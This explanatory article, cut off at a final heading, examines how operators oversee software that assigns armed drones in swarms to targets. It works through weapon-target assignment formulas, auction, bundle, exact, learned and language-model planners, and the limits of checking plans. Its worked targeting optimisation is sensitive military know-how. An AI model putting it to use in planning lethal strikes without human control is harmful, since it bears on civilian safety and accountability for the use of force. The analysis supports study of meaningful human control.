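# Human oversight of automated target and task allocation in drone swarms

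## What is allocated in a swarm, and what a human can decide about it

A drone swarm is a group of unmanned aircraft that exchange data and divide a mission among themselves, so that one person can direct the group instead of flying each machine. Someone or something must decide which drone searches which area, follows which vehicle or strikes which target. Engineers call this allocation, or assignment, and usually leave it to software called the planner, which may run on one computer on the ground or be distributed across the drones. The planner produces an allocation plan, which is a complete set of assignments for the group. The plan may go straight to the drones or first to an operator, who supervises the group and can approve, reject, change or steer what the planner proposes.

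Suppose that an operator supervises three armed drones, A, B and C, and that reconnaissance has found a radar, a mortar and a truck. Each target is to get one drone. The planner holds a value for each target and an estimate of each drone's chance of destroying it, which depends on such things as distance, warhead and battery. With invented figures, the inputs might look like this:

| | Radar (value 10) | Mortar (value 6) | Truck (value 3) |
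|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Drone B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Drone C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The planner ranks plans with an objective function, a formula that gives each plan a score. Here the formula multiplies the target's value by the drone's chance of success for each pair, then adds the results. Sending A to the radar, B to the mortar and C to the truck scores 8.0 + 2.4 + 2.4 = 12.8, and the other five plans score less. The operator sees three lines on a map and a button, and has perhaps ten seconds to decide.

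The best plan can change when its inputs change. If the mortar starts firing on friendly troops and the commander raises its value from 6 to 12, the best plan sends A to the mortar and B to the radar (15.8, against 15.2 for the old plan). If instead the enemy shoots A down on the way and the values stay the same, the best plan for the two surviving drones moves B from the mortar to the radar and leaves no drone on the mortar. Computing a new plan mid-mission is called replanning. Moving a task or target from one drone to another after the first plan is in place, as when the radar passes from A to B, is called reassignment.

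Groups of this size are already used in combat. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (2026) describes a Ukrainian group, built by the firm Swarmer, in which one operator controls a scout and two bombers. It also reports a claim by Lorenz Meier, head of the drone-software company Auterion, that when one drone using the company's swarming program Nemyx goes down, another automatically takes over its target.

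### Three decisions behind one strike

Before drone B hits the radar, people or machines have to make three decisions: whether the object is a radar that the law permits attacking, whether to attack now given the traffic and people nearby, and whether to send B rather than A or C. Everyday talk of "approving a strike" does not distinguish between these decisions, though an operator can make one of them and have no part in the others.

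*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) used a simulation from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, since much used, that separated the operator's decisions from the planner's. One person was in charge of four vehicles, one of which carried missiles. Only the operator could label targets as hostile, friendly or unknown, and every missile launch needed the operator's approval. The planner distributed the search and tracking work, and the operator could not give orders to individual vehicles.

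At an Auterion demonstration in Maryland in August 2026, one person decided all three within a few moments. According to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, the operator looked at a tank through the lead drone's camera, marked five separate patches on its image, one for each of five drones, lifted a safety cover and pressed one button. The drones then steered themselves, each fixed on its own patch. The operator had made the allocation, whereas in a Pentagon video of Nemyx from January, as the Straits Times article describes it, the operator only selects a target and the software does the rest.

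There is disagreement about which of the three matters most. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, according to an automatic UN transcript, one delegation argued that the essential question is who determines the target, and that the exact moment of engagement is secondary. It reasoned that once the people planning the attack have fixed a specific target, they have already made the critical judgment. On that view, swapping drone A for drone B changes nothing important. But the choice of drone can affect the decision to attack now. B may carry a heavier warhead, arrive two minutes later or fly in over a village, so a judgment about the danger to bystanders that was sound for A may be wrong for B. If B also has to find the target again with its own camera, it may lock on to the wrong vehicle, which puts the identification in question too.

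### From composing the plan to stopping it

An operator is most involved when they make the plan themselves, pairing each drone with its task as in the Maryland field. Software still flies the drones and guides them in the last seconds, but the operator decides which drone takes which task. This is slow work, and several people tend to share it when the group of drones is large. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, a 2023 account of five large field experiments with swarms, describes a commander who turned mission objectives into a plan, an operator who turned the plan into swarm tactics, an engineer responsible for the drones' health, and two kinds of field staff. The team settled on this division by finding out how much responsibility one person could handle.

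An operator can also choose among several plans computed by the planning software. However, the software selects which plans to show, so the operator may never learn of a better one that it left out.

More commonly, the software makes a single proposal, which the operator approves, edits or rejects. In the simulation of Clare and colleagues, a button flashed and a tone sounded whenever the planner found a schedule at least 5 per cent better than the current one. The operator then saw the current schedule, the proposed one and a working copy side by side, and could drag an unassigned task into the working copy to see whether the planner could fit it in. Human-factors researchers call this management by consent, because nothing changes until the operator agrees. The operator can veto the proposal and make some edits, but the software selects what to propose and when, and the 5 per cent improvement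 is measured by the planner's own formula, which the operator may have reason to doubt.

An operator can change the planner's goals and let it work out the individual assignments. Clare and colleagues offered operators five goals: area coverage, operator-made search tasks, target tracking, destruction of hostile targets and fuel efficiency. Ticking a goal gave it a weight of 1.0 in the objective function, and unticking it left a weight of 0.05. The exception was destruction of hostile targets, which fell to zero when unticked so that the planner could not schedule an attack the operator had not asked for. Operators can also express preferences as constraints. *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming*, a 2023 paper on disaster relief, describes a swarm that divides the search for casualties by itself, accepts such constraints, and lets the operator reassign drones by hand.

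The US military is now paying for this kind of role. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, DIU (2026), opened a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for software that takes a commander's desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language, while the human keeps a clear understanding of "what the system is doing and why". The software would still make every pairing, and it would also translate the commander's words into weights and constraints, where a misunderstanding could go unnoticed. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported that the department announced progress on 19 November. Its evaluators considered whether the entries reduced the operator's workload, but the results will be published only after the competition ends, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator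 Moves Ahead* (2026).

At the far end, the operator can only stop the swarm. The planner forms the plan and the drones carry it out unless the operator intervenes, which is called management by exception. *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A swarm fits that definition if software also picks its targets. A Swedish drone came close to this in 2026, when it picked its own target and bombed it, relying on a map that people had drawn (Amir, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, 2026). Stopping a swarm requires a working radio link and an operator who notices the error in time. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states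 to keep the ability to deactivate a weapon in their draft text, alongside an assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters.

Few systems fit at a single point on this scale. The operator in the MIT simulation had full authority over launches, shared authority over the schedule, and no authority over some later changes. After the operator accepted a schedule, the drones could swap tasks among themselves without waiting for the ground station, so a drone could end up with a task the operator had not accepted for it.

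### Why software allocates and why people stay

Allocation is automated partly because the number of possible plans grows so quickly with the number of drones and targets. Three drones and three targets allow six one-to-one plans. Ten of each allow 3,628,800, and twenty of each allow more than two quintillion. If several drones may go for the same target, twenty drones and twenty targets allow about 10²⁶ plans. Algorithms can find good plans without listing them all, but a person cannot do this by eye, especially while the targets move. Clare and colleagues expected replanning during a mission to cut the time for a decision from minutes or hours to "mere seconds".

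Jamming and terrain can also cut radio links, and a swarm that had to check each change with a ground station would stall. In the MIT system, every drone therefore carried its own copy of the planning software, bid for tasks and settled conflicts with its neighbours, so that the mission could continue with a broken link. *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026) describes a search-and-rescue design that also allocates tasks by competitive bidding, with no central arbiter. Tasks from the operator take priority, but the swarm also allocates tasks it discovers itself, so the operator does not define everything to be allocated.

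The first reason to keep people in the process is that the formula leaves out things that matter. Clare and colleagues call optimisation algorithms brittle because they weigh only the quantities their designers picked in advance. The disaster-relief swarm minimised the total energy required by its allocation, which is sensible but does not necessarily reach the worst-hurt people first. The score in the example above has no term for whether a truck driver has got out with his hands up.

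The data can also be wrong. The truck may be an ambulance, or the 0.8 may be based on a battery reading from before the cold set in. *HECTOR* (2026), a paper on supervising fleets of robots, states that no universal metric reliably predicts whether a plan will stay sound once execution begins, and concludes that human expertise is essential for validating it. Without such a metric, the software cannot reliably check its own plan, but it does not follow that a person can, particularly one who sees the same faulty data on a screen.

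*Box V* (2026), a statement by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots at the UN talks, welcomed the draft text's principle that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. Somebody has to answer for a strike, which is a reason to give that person real power over it. An operator who can only press a button, and has only a few seconds to do so, might be blamed for a strike they had little power over.

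Operators of fast planners work under conditions that encourage automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Clare and colleagues trace this bias to people's inability to see how the software reached its solution, or whether the solution is the best one, especially under time pressure.

Meaningful human control requires people to understand a weapon well enough, and have enough power over it, for the decision to use force to be truly theirs. There is no agreed test for how much is enough. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) treats the UN draft's phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", as equivalent to meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots lists an adequate understanding of the weapon's effects as a key component of meaningful human control. States adopted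 a consensus report in September 2026 that requires human control and judgment, but Russia told the following meeting that each state should decide the forms of such control for itself, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), an automatic transcript.

### Can people judge such plans, and do they?

Effective oversight of allocation depends on whether operators can tell a bad plan from a good one with the information on the screen and the seconds available, and on what they actually do when the system proposes a plan. An operator may not look for an error they could have found, or may study every plan carefully and still have no way of finding it.

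A count of approvals is not enough to answer either question. If the planner is right 95 times in 100, an operator who approves every plan unread will also be right 95 times and will look much like an expert. The two differ in how they handle the five bad plans, so the useful measure is the rate of correct rejection, which is how often the operator turns down a plan that is wrong or inferior. Measuring it requires knowing which plans were bad.

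Mathematics can establish how much work it takes a human or a machine to find a best plan, or to check that a given plan is the best, but not whether a tired officer will actually do the checking.

Experiments provide the best evidence on how operators behave because researchers can plant bad plans and count what happens, though the conditions are less realistic. Clare and colleagues tested thirty students and researchers in 20-minute missions with sensors that never erred. The participants' average age was 21, and only one had military experience. An earlier experiment on the same system had found no difference in performance or workload between people with and without military experience, which weakens the usual objection to testing students. The lack of danger and the perfect sensors still limit the results, especially since doubtful data are one of the main reasons to have an operator.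 User tests of explanation methods share these limits, but they can distinguish operators who understand a plan better from those who merely trust it more.

Air and missile defence offers decades of evidence from trained crews using live weapons against real threats, which the laboratory lacks. However, its best-documented cases are accidents, and investigators rarely know how many sound recommendations crews accepted or how many bad ones they caught. The newer record of drone swarms shows which roles armies actually give their operators, but much of it comes from companies with products to sell. RTVI's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the Bloomberg report, reports Meier as saying that a human must at present confirm a target the AI has chosen, but gives no figure for how often the human refuses. Law and doctrine bear on what an approval must cover, and therefore on which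 changes by the swarm would need a new one.

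## How allocation algorithms work

In the radar example, every target got exactly one drone, so the planner could score each pairing separately and add up the results. But commanders often want two or three drones on a valuable target in case one misses. A second drone then helps only if the first one fails, so its value depends on where the other drones are sent. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. It goes back to Manne's 1958 paper *A Target-Assignment Problem*, which noted its close resemblance to matching staff to jobs and showed that a linear formula usually gives a close approximation.

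### The weapon-target assignment formula

The planner looks for the plan that leaves the least expected target value standing:

minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ · Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

The index i numbers the weapons, here drones, and j numbers the targets. Vⱼ is the value of target j, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that drone i destroys it, so 1 − pᵢⱼ is the probability that the drone misses. The plan is the set of xᵢⱼ, each of which is 1 if drone i goes to target j and 0 otherwise. Every drone goes to one target, so its x values add up to 1. Π multiplies over the drones and Σ adds over the targets. Any number to the power 0 is 1, so drones sent elsewhere don't change the product, which is the target's chance of surviving all the drones sent at it.

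Suppose that target 1 is worth 10 and target 2 is worth 6, and that three drones have these chances of a kill:

| | Target 1 (value 10) | Target 2 (value 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Drone B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Drone C | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Each of the three drones can go to either target, so there are eight possible plans. If A and C attack target 1, it survives with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which leaves an expected value of 1.00. If B attacks target 2 alone, the expected value left is 6 × 0.4 = 2.40.

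| Sent to target 1 | Sent to target 2 | Value left, target 1 | Value left, target 2 | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | none | 0.40 | 6.00 | 6.40 |
| A, B | C | 0.80 | 3.60 | 4.40 |
| A, C | B | 1.00 | 2.40 | **3.40** |
| A | B, C | 2.00 | 1.44 | 3.44 |
| B, C | A | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| B | A, C | 4.00 | 1.80 | 5.80 |
| C | A, B | 5.00 | 1.20 | 6.20 |
| none | A, B, C | 10.00 | 0.72 | 10.72 |

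The best plan leaves an expected target value of 3.40 and the second-best leaves 3.44. They differ only in where C goes. The best plan sends C to target 1, but sending it to target 2 becomes better if the commander values target 1 below 9.6 instead of at 10. At a value of 9, for example, sending C to target 1 leaves 3.30 and sending it to target 2 leaves 3.24. The choice also changes if C's chance against target 1 is below 0.48 instead of 0.50. Estimating that chance to within 0.02 at 95 per cent confidence would take about 2,400 test attacks. Designers can add a penalty for changing the plan so that C does not switch between targets with every small correction to the data.

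The two plans have nearly the same score but carry quite different risks. With C on target 1, target 1 has a 10 per cent chance of surviving and target 2 has a 40 per cent chance. With C on target 2, the chances are 20 and 24 per cent. A commander with troops in range of target 2 would probably not regard the plans as equivalent. An operator who sees only the winning plan and its score would not know that there was a close alternative.

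The formula also assumes that drones miss independently. If smoke over target 1 would blind both A and C, the product overstates the benefit of adding C. In the extreme case, where C misses whenever the better drone on the same target misses, C contributes nothing on either target and both plans leave 4.40.

### One drone per target: the auction

When each drone must take a different target, the value of each pairing is fixed, which makes planning much easier. *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions* (Bertsekas, 2023) describes a family of methods that solve this one-to-one problem by imitating an auction. Each target has a number called its price, and a drone's profit from a target is the value of the pairing minus that price.

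A drone without a target picks the target that offers it the highest profit. It raises that target's price until the profit equals that of its second-best choice, then adds a small amount, ε. The drone now holds the target, and any drone that held it before must bid again. The auction ends when every drone has a target.

The radar, mortar and truck from the earlier example can serve as a test. In that order, the pairings score 8.0, 4.2 and 2.7 for A, 5.0, 2.4 and 2.7 for B, and 4.0, 1.2 and 2.4 for C. With all prices starting at zero and ε set to 0.1, four bids settle the matter:

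| Bid | Drone | Profit from radar, mortar, truck | Target taken | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 8.0, 4.2, 2.7 | radar | 3.9 |
| 2 | B | 1.1, 2.4, 2.7 | truck | 0.4 |
| 3 | C | 0.1, 1.2, 2.0 | truck, displacing B | 1.3 |
| 4 | B | 1.1, 2.4, 1.4 | mortar | 1.1 |

The auction finds the best plan, which scores 12.8. Bertsekas shows that the final plan can score below the best one by at most ε times the number of drones, which is 0.3 here. The runner-up scores 11.9, or 0.9 below the best, so the auction could not have ended with that plan.

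The extra ε prevents deadlock. Without it, if three drones want the same two equally good targets and the third target is worthless, they can displace one another forever at unchanged prices. With a small ε, prices rise, but slowly. If the two targets are worth 10 each and ε is 0.01, the auction would take roughly a thousand bids, which Bertsekas calls a price war. One remedy is to run the auction with a large ε to get rough prices, then again with smaller values. Another is for the competing drones to raise the contested prices together in a single step. The final prices from one auction can also serve as starting prices for the next, which saves a lot of computing when the data have changed only slightly, as in replanning.

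A display could show the operator the prices, which measure how contested each target is, or the sequence of bids, which explains why B goes to the mortar. B preferred the truck but lost it to C, whose next-best option was much worse. A display that listed only B's own scores would therefore make the assignment look like a mistake. The operator cannot tell from the bids whether the values and chances behind them are right.

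If one computer runs the auction, it holds the whole plan. Bertsekas notes that the method still works when the bidders run on separate machines and at different times. The prices and pairings may then be spread over several drones, and a ground station has to collect them before it can display the plan.

### Greedy and market methods

The auction in this form cannot handle the weapon-target problem directly, because it needs one fixed value for each pairing. C is worth 5.0 against target 1 if nothing else is assigned to it, but only 1.0 once A is. A greedy method handles this by making one assignment at a time, always choosing the pairing with the largest immediate gain, and then recalculating the remaining values. It never revises an earlier assignment.

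In the two-target example, the greedy method first assigns A to target 1, which removes 8.0 of expected value. It then assigns B to target 2, where B removes the most value, 3.6. C would remove 1.0 at target 1 and 0.96 at target 2, so the method assigns it to target 1. This is the best plan, and it comes with a short record that an operator could read in a few seconds, which shows that C's two options were nearly equal.

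The same method goes wrong on the radar example. It gives A the radar for 8.0 and B the truck for 2.7, which leaves C with the mortar for 1.2. The total is 11.9, although another allocation would have given 12.8. Each entry in the record still looks sensible, because the record lists only immediate gains and not what C loses through B's choice. The planner usually runs on one computer, which holds both the plan and the record.

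Market methods divide the calculation among the drones. *Large-scale Task/Target Assignment for UAV Fleets* (Karaman and Inalhan, 2008) treated the drones as a market for tasks and targets. In outline, a method of this kind announces prices for the tasks, each drone calculates which set of tasks would earn it the most, and the method adjusts the prices until the drones' bids are compatible. A ground station could display the prices and the accepted bids. The routes that each drone calculated and rejected would normally stay on board, so the operator could see that a drone had bid for a particular target but not what else it could have done.

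### The consensus-based bundle algorithm

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presented the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which gives each drone a list of tasks and relies only on messages between neighbours. The algorithm alternates between two phases until nothing changes. The drones in the MIT simulation by Clare and colleagues used it to bid.

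In the bidding phase, each drone builds a list of tasks, called a bundle. It starts with the task that would add most to its score, then repeatedly adds the task that would raise the score most given those already in the bundle, up to a set limit. Its bid for a task is the amount the task would add to its score. A drone adds a task only if its bid would beat the highest bid for that task it has heard of so far.

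In the conflict-resolution phase, the drones share the highest bid they know of for each task, who made it, and how recent that information is. When two drones have claimed the same task, the higher bidder keeps it. The other drone gives up that task and every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those later bids assuming it would also do the lost task. If B had added the mortar first and then a truck parked next to it, losing the mortar would mean giving up the truck too, at least until the next round of bidding. One lost bid can therefore change several assignments on the operator's map.

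In the radar example, if the bundle algorithm allows each drone only one task, all three drones first bid for the radar, and A wins with 8.0 against 5.0 and 4.0. B and C then bid for the truck, and B wins with 2.7 against 2.4. C takes the mortar for 1.2. The total is 11.9, the same as for the greedy method, whereas Bertsekas's auction reached 12.8 with the same data. The totals differ because Bertsekas's bids include the gap between a drone's best and second-best options, which the bundle algorithm's bids leave out. B would lose only 0.3 by taking the mortar instead of the truck, while C would lose 1.2. An operator who knew the data but not the algorithm could not predict the plan.

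Choi and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the scoring, the drones will settle on a conflict-free assignment, in which no two drones hold the same task. This is true even if the drones have somewhat different information about the situation. A conflict-free assignment can still be a poor one, and it can leave tasks without a drone.

They also proved a limit on how poor the plan can be. It will reach at least half the best possible score if three conditions hold:

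- No task becomes worth more to a drone because the drone has already taken on another one.
- The drones calculate their scores from the same accurate data.
- The drones stay connected for long enough to reach agreement.

Under these conditions the drones arrive at the same plan as a central greedy planner. That plan can score little more than half of the best possible total. Suppose drone A scores 10 on the radar and 9.9 on the mortar, while drone B scores 9.9 on the radar and nothing on the mortar. The greedy plan assigns A to the radar, so B can add nothing and the total is 10. Assigning A to the mortar and B to the radar would score 19.8.

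Military tasks often break the condition on task values. A strike may be worth something only if another drone is tracking the target at the same time, so taking on one task raises the value of the other. Two extensions of the algorithm handle such cases. *Decentralized task allocation for heterogeneous teams with cooperation constraints* (2010) covers missions in which the rules of engagement require certain drones to work together. It splits a joint task into parts and adjusts their scores when cooperation is preferred but not required. When cooperation is required, a further procedure removes tasks that do not meet the requirement. *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, by Whitten, Choi and colleagues, adds tasks whose value depends on whether, or when, another task is done. Drones can bid pessimistically, waiting until a partner has committed, or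 optimistically, expecting that one will. A task may therefore appear as assigned on the operator's screen and then disappear because no partner committed.

In the MIT simulation, Clare and colleagues showed operators the tasks that the bidding had left unassigned, but not the bids. A graph compared the score of the current plan with the predicted score of the proposed one. The comparison screen summarised each schedule by the area the vehicles would search and the percentage of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks it covered. Operators who disliked what the vehicles were doing could create new tasks to force another round of bidding.

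The ground station produced the proposed schedule by predicting how the vehicles would bid, and the operator approved or rejected it before they bid. The approval would therefore cover the final pairings only to the extent that the prediction was right.

The whole plan may not be stored in any one place. Each drone keeps its own bundle of tasks and a list of which drone has won each task. These lists match once the drones agree, but the order in which a drone will carry out its tasks may be stored only on that drone. The lists can differ during bidding or when a link has failed, and the ground station can show only the latest version it has received.

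### Exact and heuristic optimisation

Exact methods find the best plan without examining each one individually. They rule out whole groups of plans by showing that no plan in the group can beat the best found so far. In the two-target example, suppose the planner has already found the plan that leaves 3.40. It next checks the two plans in which A and B both attack target 1. It calculates an optimistic estimate for them by assuming that C could attack both targets at once. Even then 4.00 would be left, so it discards both plans. The same method gives 3.80 when A attacks target 2 and B attacks target 1, and 5.72 when both attack target 2. These three estimates rule out six of the eight plans. In the remaining two, A attacks target 1 and B attacks target 2, so the planner only has to choose C's target.

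In 2007, Ahuja, Kumar, Jha and Orlin wrote in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* that no existing exact method could solve the problem even for 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their own algorithms handled up to 80 of each. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) cut the time for large problems to seconds in *Solving Large‐Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch‐Price‐And‐Cut*, so slowness is no longer a general argument against exact planning.

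*An Exact Branch-Price-and-Cut Algorithm for the Vehicle Routing Problem with Floating Targets* (2026) describes the steps of branch-price-and-cut for a problem related to weapon-target assignment. The solver starts with a small pool of candidate routes and finds the best combination, allowing fractions for now, such as half of one route and half of another. It then searches for new routes that would improve the result ("pricing") and repeats this until it finds none. It adds constraints that rule out fractional answers without losing the best whole-number one ("cutting"). If fractions still remain, it splits the problem into cases ("branching") and drops any case whose optimistic estimate is no better than the best complete plan so far. In a weapon-target problem, a candidate could be a set of drones for one target instead of a route.

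One computer has to receive all the data, and it then holds the whole plan. It can show the operator the plan's score and a limit on how much better any other plan could be. It can also calculate the effect of a change, such as sending C to target 2, by fixing that assignment and solving the problem again. In the example, this change would lower the score by 0.04. The intermediate steps are of little use to the operator, since many of them involve fractions of plans that no drone could fly. The limit on improvement applies only to the formula, so if someone enters a wrong target value, the solver will still prove that a plan is the best one for that value.

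Heuristic methods give up this guarantee in exchange for speed or flexibility. *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019) cites work on genetic algorithms, ant colony optimisation, tabu search and greedy rules. A genetic algorithm would represent the best plan in the example as 1-2-1, meaning A to target 1, B to target 2 and C to target 1. It keeps a population of such strings, combines parts of the better ones and randomly changes some digits. Tabu search starts from one plan and moves or swaps drones, using a list of recent moves to avoid cycling back to earlier plans. Ant colony optimisation is more likely to try pairings that have appeared in good plans.

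These methods can stop at any moment and return the best plan found so far, which suits a planner with a deadline. The operator could see that plan's score and how it improved during the search, but how far it falls short of the best possible plan is usually unknown, even to the software. Several of the methods use random numbers, so running one twice on the same data can produce different plans. An operator who presses "replan" and sees C change targets may wrongly think that something has happened on the ground. The search normally runs on one computer, so the complete plan is at least available there.

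### Learned allocators

A learned allocator requires most of its computation before the mission, when engineers train a neural network on many simulated cases. The network may learn to imitate the plans of a slower solver, or it may learn by trial and error from a reward for good results (reinforcement learning). During the mission, it takes in the positions of drones and targets, along with any other inputs it was trained on, and quickly produces a score for each drone-target pairing. A simple rule or a conventional assignment algorithm can then turn these scores into a plan without conflicts.

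A network trained with the objective function does not have to calculate it during the mission. With the formula, C changes targets exactly when the value of target 1 falls below 9.6. A network might switch at 9.2 or 10.3, or behave differently on a map unlike those in its training. It might give C a score of 0.51 for target 1 and 0.49 for target 2. These scores need not correspond to either drone's chance of a hit or to the 0.04 difference between the plans, even though they look like probabilities. A ground station that has the data can still score the network's plan with the original formula and show the result next to the plan.

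Some learned systems run a copy of the neural network on every drone, and each copy selects its drone's task based on what that drone can sense. The group's allocation is then the set of tasks the drones are doing. There may be no list of bids or winners to display, in which case a ground station would have to infer the plan from the drones' reports or movements.

### Language-model planners

Planners based on large language models let the operator state a mission in ordinary words. Tests from 2026 suggest that these models are more useful for interpreting the mission than for deciding which robot does what.

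*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on simulated emergencies in a chemical plant, with 40 robots. The end-to-end designs, in which a language model directly wrote each robot's action sequence, completed fewer than 26 per cent of their tasks, and 44 per cent of their errors were in assigning steps to robots. A hybrid called LiP-LLM, which left the scheduling to an optimisation model, made one assignment error, against four to eight for others. The purely language-based planners were also less consistent when the same situation was repeated. Chen and colleagues' own system completed 96 per cent of its tasks. They also chose the competing designs and ran the comparison, so the exact margins deserve some caution, but the assignment errors are what one would expect from a text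 generator given a combinatorial problem.

In one system, formal rules fix the permissible order of tasks, such as rescuing the injured before repairing a tank. A language model breaks each task into steps, with help from the operator, and an optimiser assigns the steps to robots in about 0.6 seconds on average. A commercial exact solver needed more than 600 seconds to assign and schedule 15 steps among 5 robots, a problem with about 30 billion possible assignments even before scheduling is considered. The two times do not measure the same thing, because the fast optimiser handles around 16 steps at a time and revises its decisions as the mission goes on. It therefore does not guarantee the best plan for the mission as a whole.

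The operator can confirm the interpretation of the mission, choose between step sequences and change assignments by dragging tasks on a screen. When the researchers removed human verification, the quality of the plans, as judged against experts' solutions, fell from 9.8 to 5.9. This is good evidence that people can improve the interpretation and the choice of steps, but weaker evidence about allocation, which moves much faster. In an 11-minute mission, the system recomputed the assignments for one group of robots 43 times, or about once every 15 seconds, while one operator supervised five groups. Most of the operator's 140 inputs were for identifying things the robots had seen. In one case, a vehicle was on its way to fetch water when a drone found a closer source, and the software redirected the vehicle, cutting the expected time from 40 to 23 seconds. A cloud server kept the overall state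 of the tasks, and each tablet assigned steps within its own group.

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) allocates points to drones with a fixed greedy routine instead of a language model. In an early version, the language model wrote its own code for distributing routes, but one model silently rescaled the coordinates, which shifted every route. In the finished system, the operator types a request, such as to check some houses for fire, and a model marks up to 15 points on an archive map. The routine starts with the point farthest from the base and gives each point to the drone whose round trip would be shortest with that point added. The same points therefore always produce the same routes, whichever model chose them.

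The system found the incident in 244 of 255 simulated missions. In five of the eleven failures, the model had placed no point near the incident, so even a perfect division of points among the drones would not have helped. Flight time with N drones was roughly 332 + 174/N seconds. The 332 seconds stays constant because every drone has to fly out and back however the points are divided. The researchers suggest showing the operator this forecast before launch to make clear how little time a fifth drone would save.

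The ground station computes all the routes, so the whole plan exists in one place. Before dispatch, however, the operator sees a map with the chosen points. The software divides these points among the drones as part of the dispatch command. An operator could notice that a house has no point on it, but would approve the mission before the software had decided which drone goes to each point. Sautenkov and colleagues did not test the system with human operators, and they name error detection as the first question for a user study.

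## Whether a person can check a plan they did not compute

If the whole plan reaches the operator's screen before any drone moves, checking it can mean asking four different questions: whether the drones can carry it out, whether it breaks a rule, whether another plan would score higher by the planner's formula, and whether that formula measures what the commander wants.

| Check | What a person can see | What takes computation |
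|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | A drone with two tasks at the same moment, a target with no drone | Battery use, arrival times and radio range for every route |
| Rules | A strike beside a hospital, a vehicle that looks civilian on camera | Whether every route stays clear of every no-fly zone |
| Best score | Gross waste, such as five drones on one truck | Whether any other plan scores higher |
| Right goal | That the plan neglects something the commander cares about | How the plan would change with other weights |

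Checking feasibility and the mechanical rules takes little computation. A program can take one drone at a time, add up the legs of its route and compare the total with its battery, so checking twice as many drones takes roughly twice as much work. But the program checks the plan against stored data, and part of the plan may not exist yet. In *HECTOR*, where the operator approves teams and their tasks, the number and location of the subtasks may be unknown when the operator releases a mission, so nobody can check in advance whether the robots can manage them. One simulated case involved 80 robots, 30 tasks and 450 subtasks.

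Other rules require judgement. A person can judge from a camera image whether a vehicle is an ambulance, without considering the rest of the plan. If they have ten seconds to check twenty targets one at a time, they have half a second for each.

A person also has to judge whether the score is the right one, though a computer can set out the options. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) adds the cost of the weapons to the usual formula, so the planner has two goals, destroying target value and saving weapons. There is then no single best plan, only a frontier of plans on which doing better on one goal means doing worse on the other. In the earlier example with two targets, sending all three drones leaves 3.40 of expected target value, the best plan with two drones leaves 4.40, and the best with one leaves 8.00. The software can calculate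 these figures, but the commander has to decide whether destroying another 1.00 of expected target value is worth a third drone.

### How hard it is to find the best plan, and to prove it

If each of 20 drones can be sent to any of 10 targets, there are 10²⁰ possible plans. A computer that scored a billion plans a second would need more than 3,000 years to score them all. A large number of plans does not by itself make the best one hard to find. Pairing 20 drones with 20 targets, one each, also allows far too many plans to score individually, yet the Hungarian method finds the best one directly. According to *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), the method's computing time grows with the cube of the number of drones or targets, so doubling that number multiplies the time by about eight.

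No method with such a guarantee is known for the weapon-target assignment problem, in which several drones may attack the same target. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that a yes-or-no version of this problem is NP-complete. The question in that version, set out in nearly42's *Weapon-target assignment problem* (2013), is whether some plan leaves an expected target value of at most a given number k. If the answer is yes, such a plan proves it, because anyone can calculate the plan's score and compare it with k. For k = 4, the plan that leaves 3.40 is a proof that takes only a few multiplications to check. The class NP consists of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs of this kind. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it. A method that solved every weapon-target problem in a time that grew only as a fixed power of its size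 would therefore solve all the others too, and nobody has found one.

An operator can easily confirm a proposed plan's score. To confirm that the plan is the best, the operator needs proof that no other plan scores better, which the plan alone does not provide. That proof may have to be very long. If a short one always existed, the complexity classes NP and co-NP would be equal, which most theorists doubt.

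These results describe how the work grows in the worst case, so they do not show that any particular problem with 20 drones is hard. Fast exact methods exist when all the weapons are identical, or when each target can receive at most one weapon. For the standard problem, Bertsimas and Paskov report that their exact solver scales to 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) describes exact methods as impractical for large real-world allocations with several objectives. The two statements are partly compatible, because the problem becomes harder than the standard one when values and probabilities change from round to round or when there are several objectives. But when the data are fixed and one person could supervise the swarm, NP-completeness is a weak reason for giving the operator a plan without any proof of its quality.

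### Prices as proof

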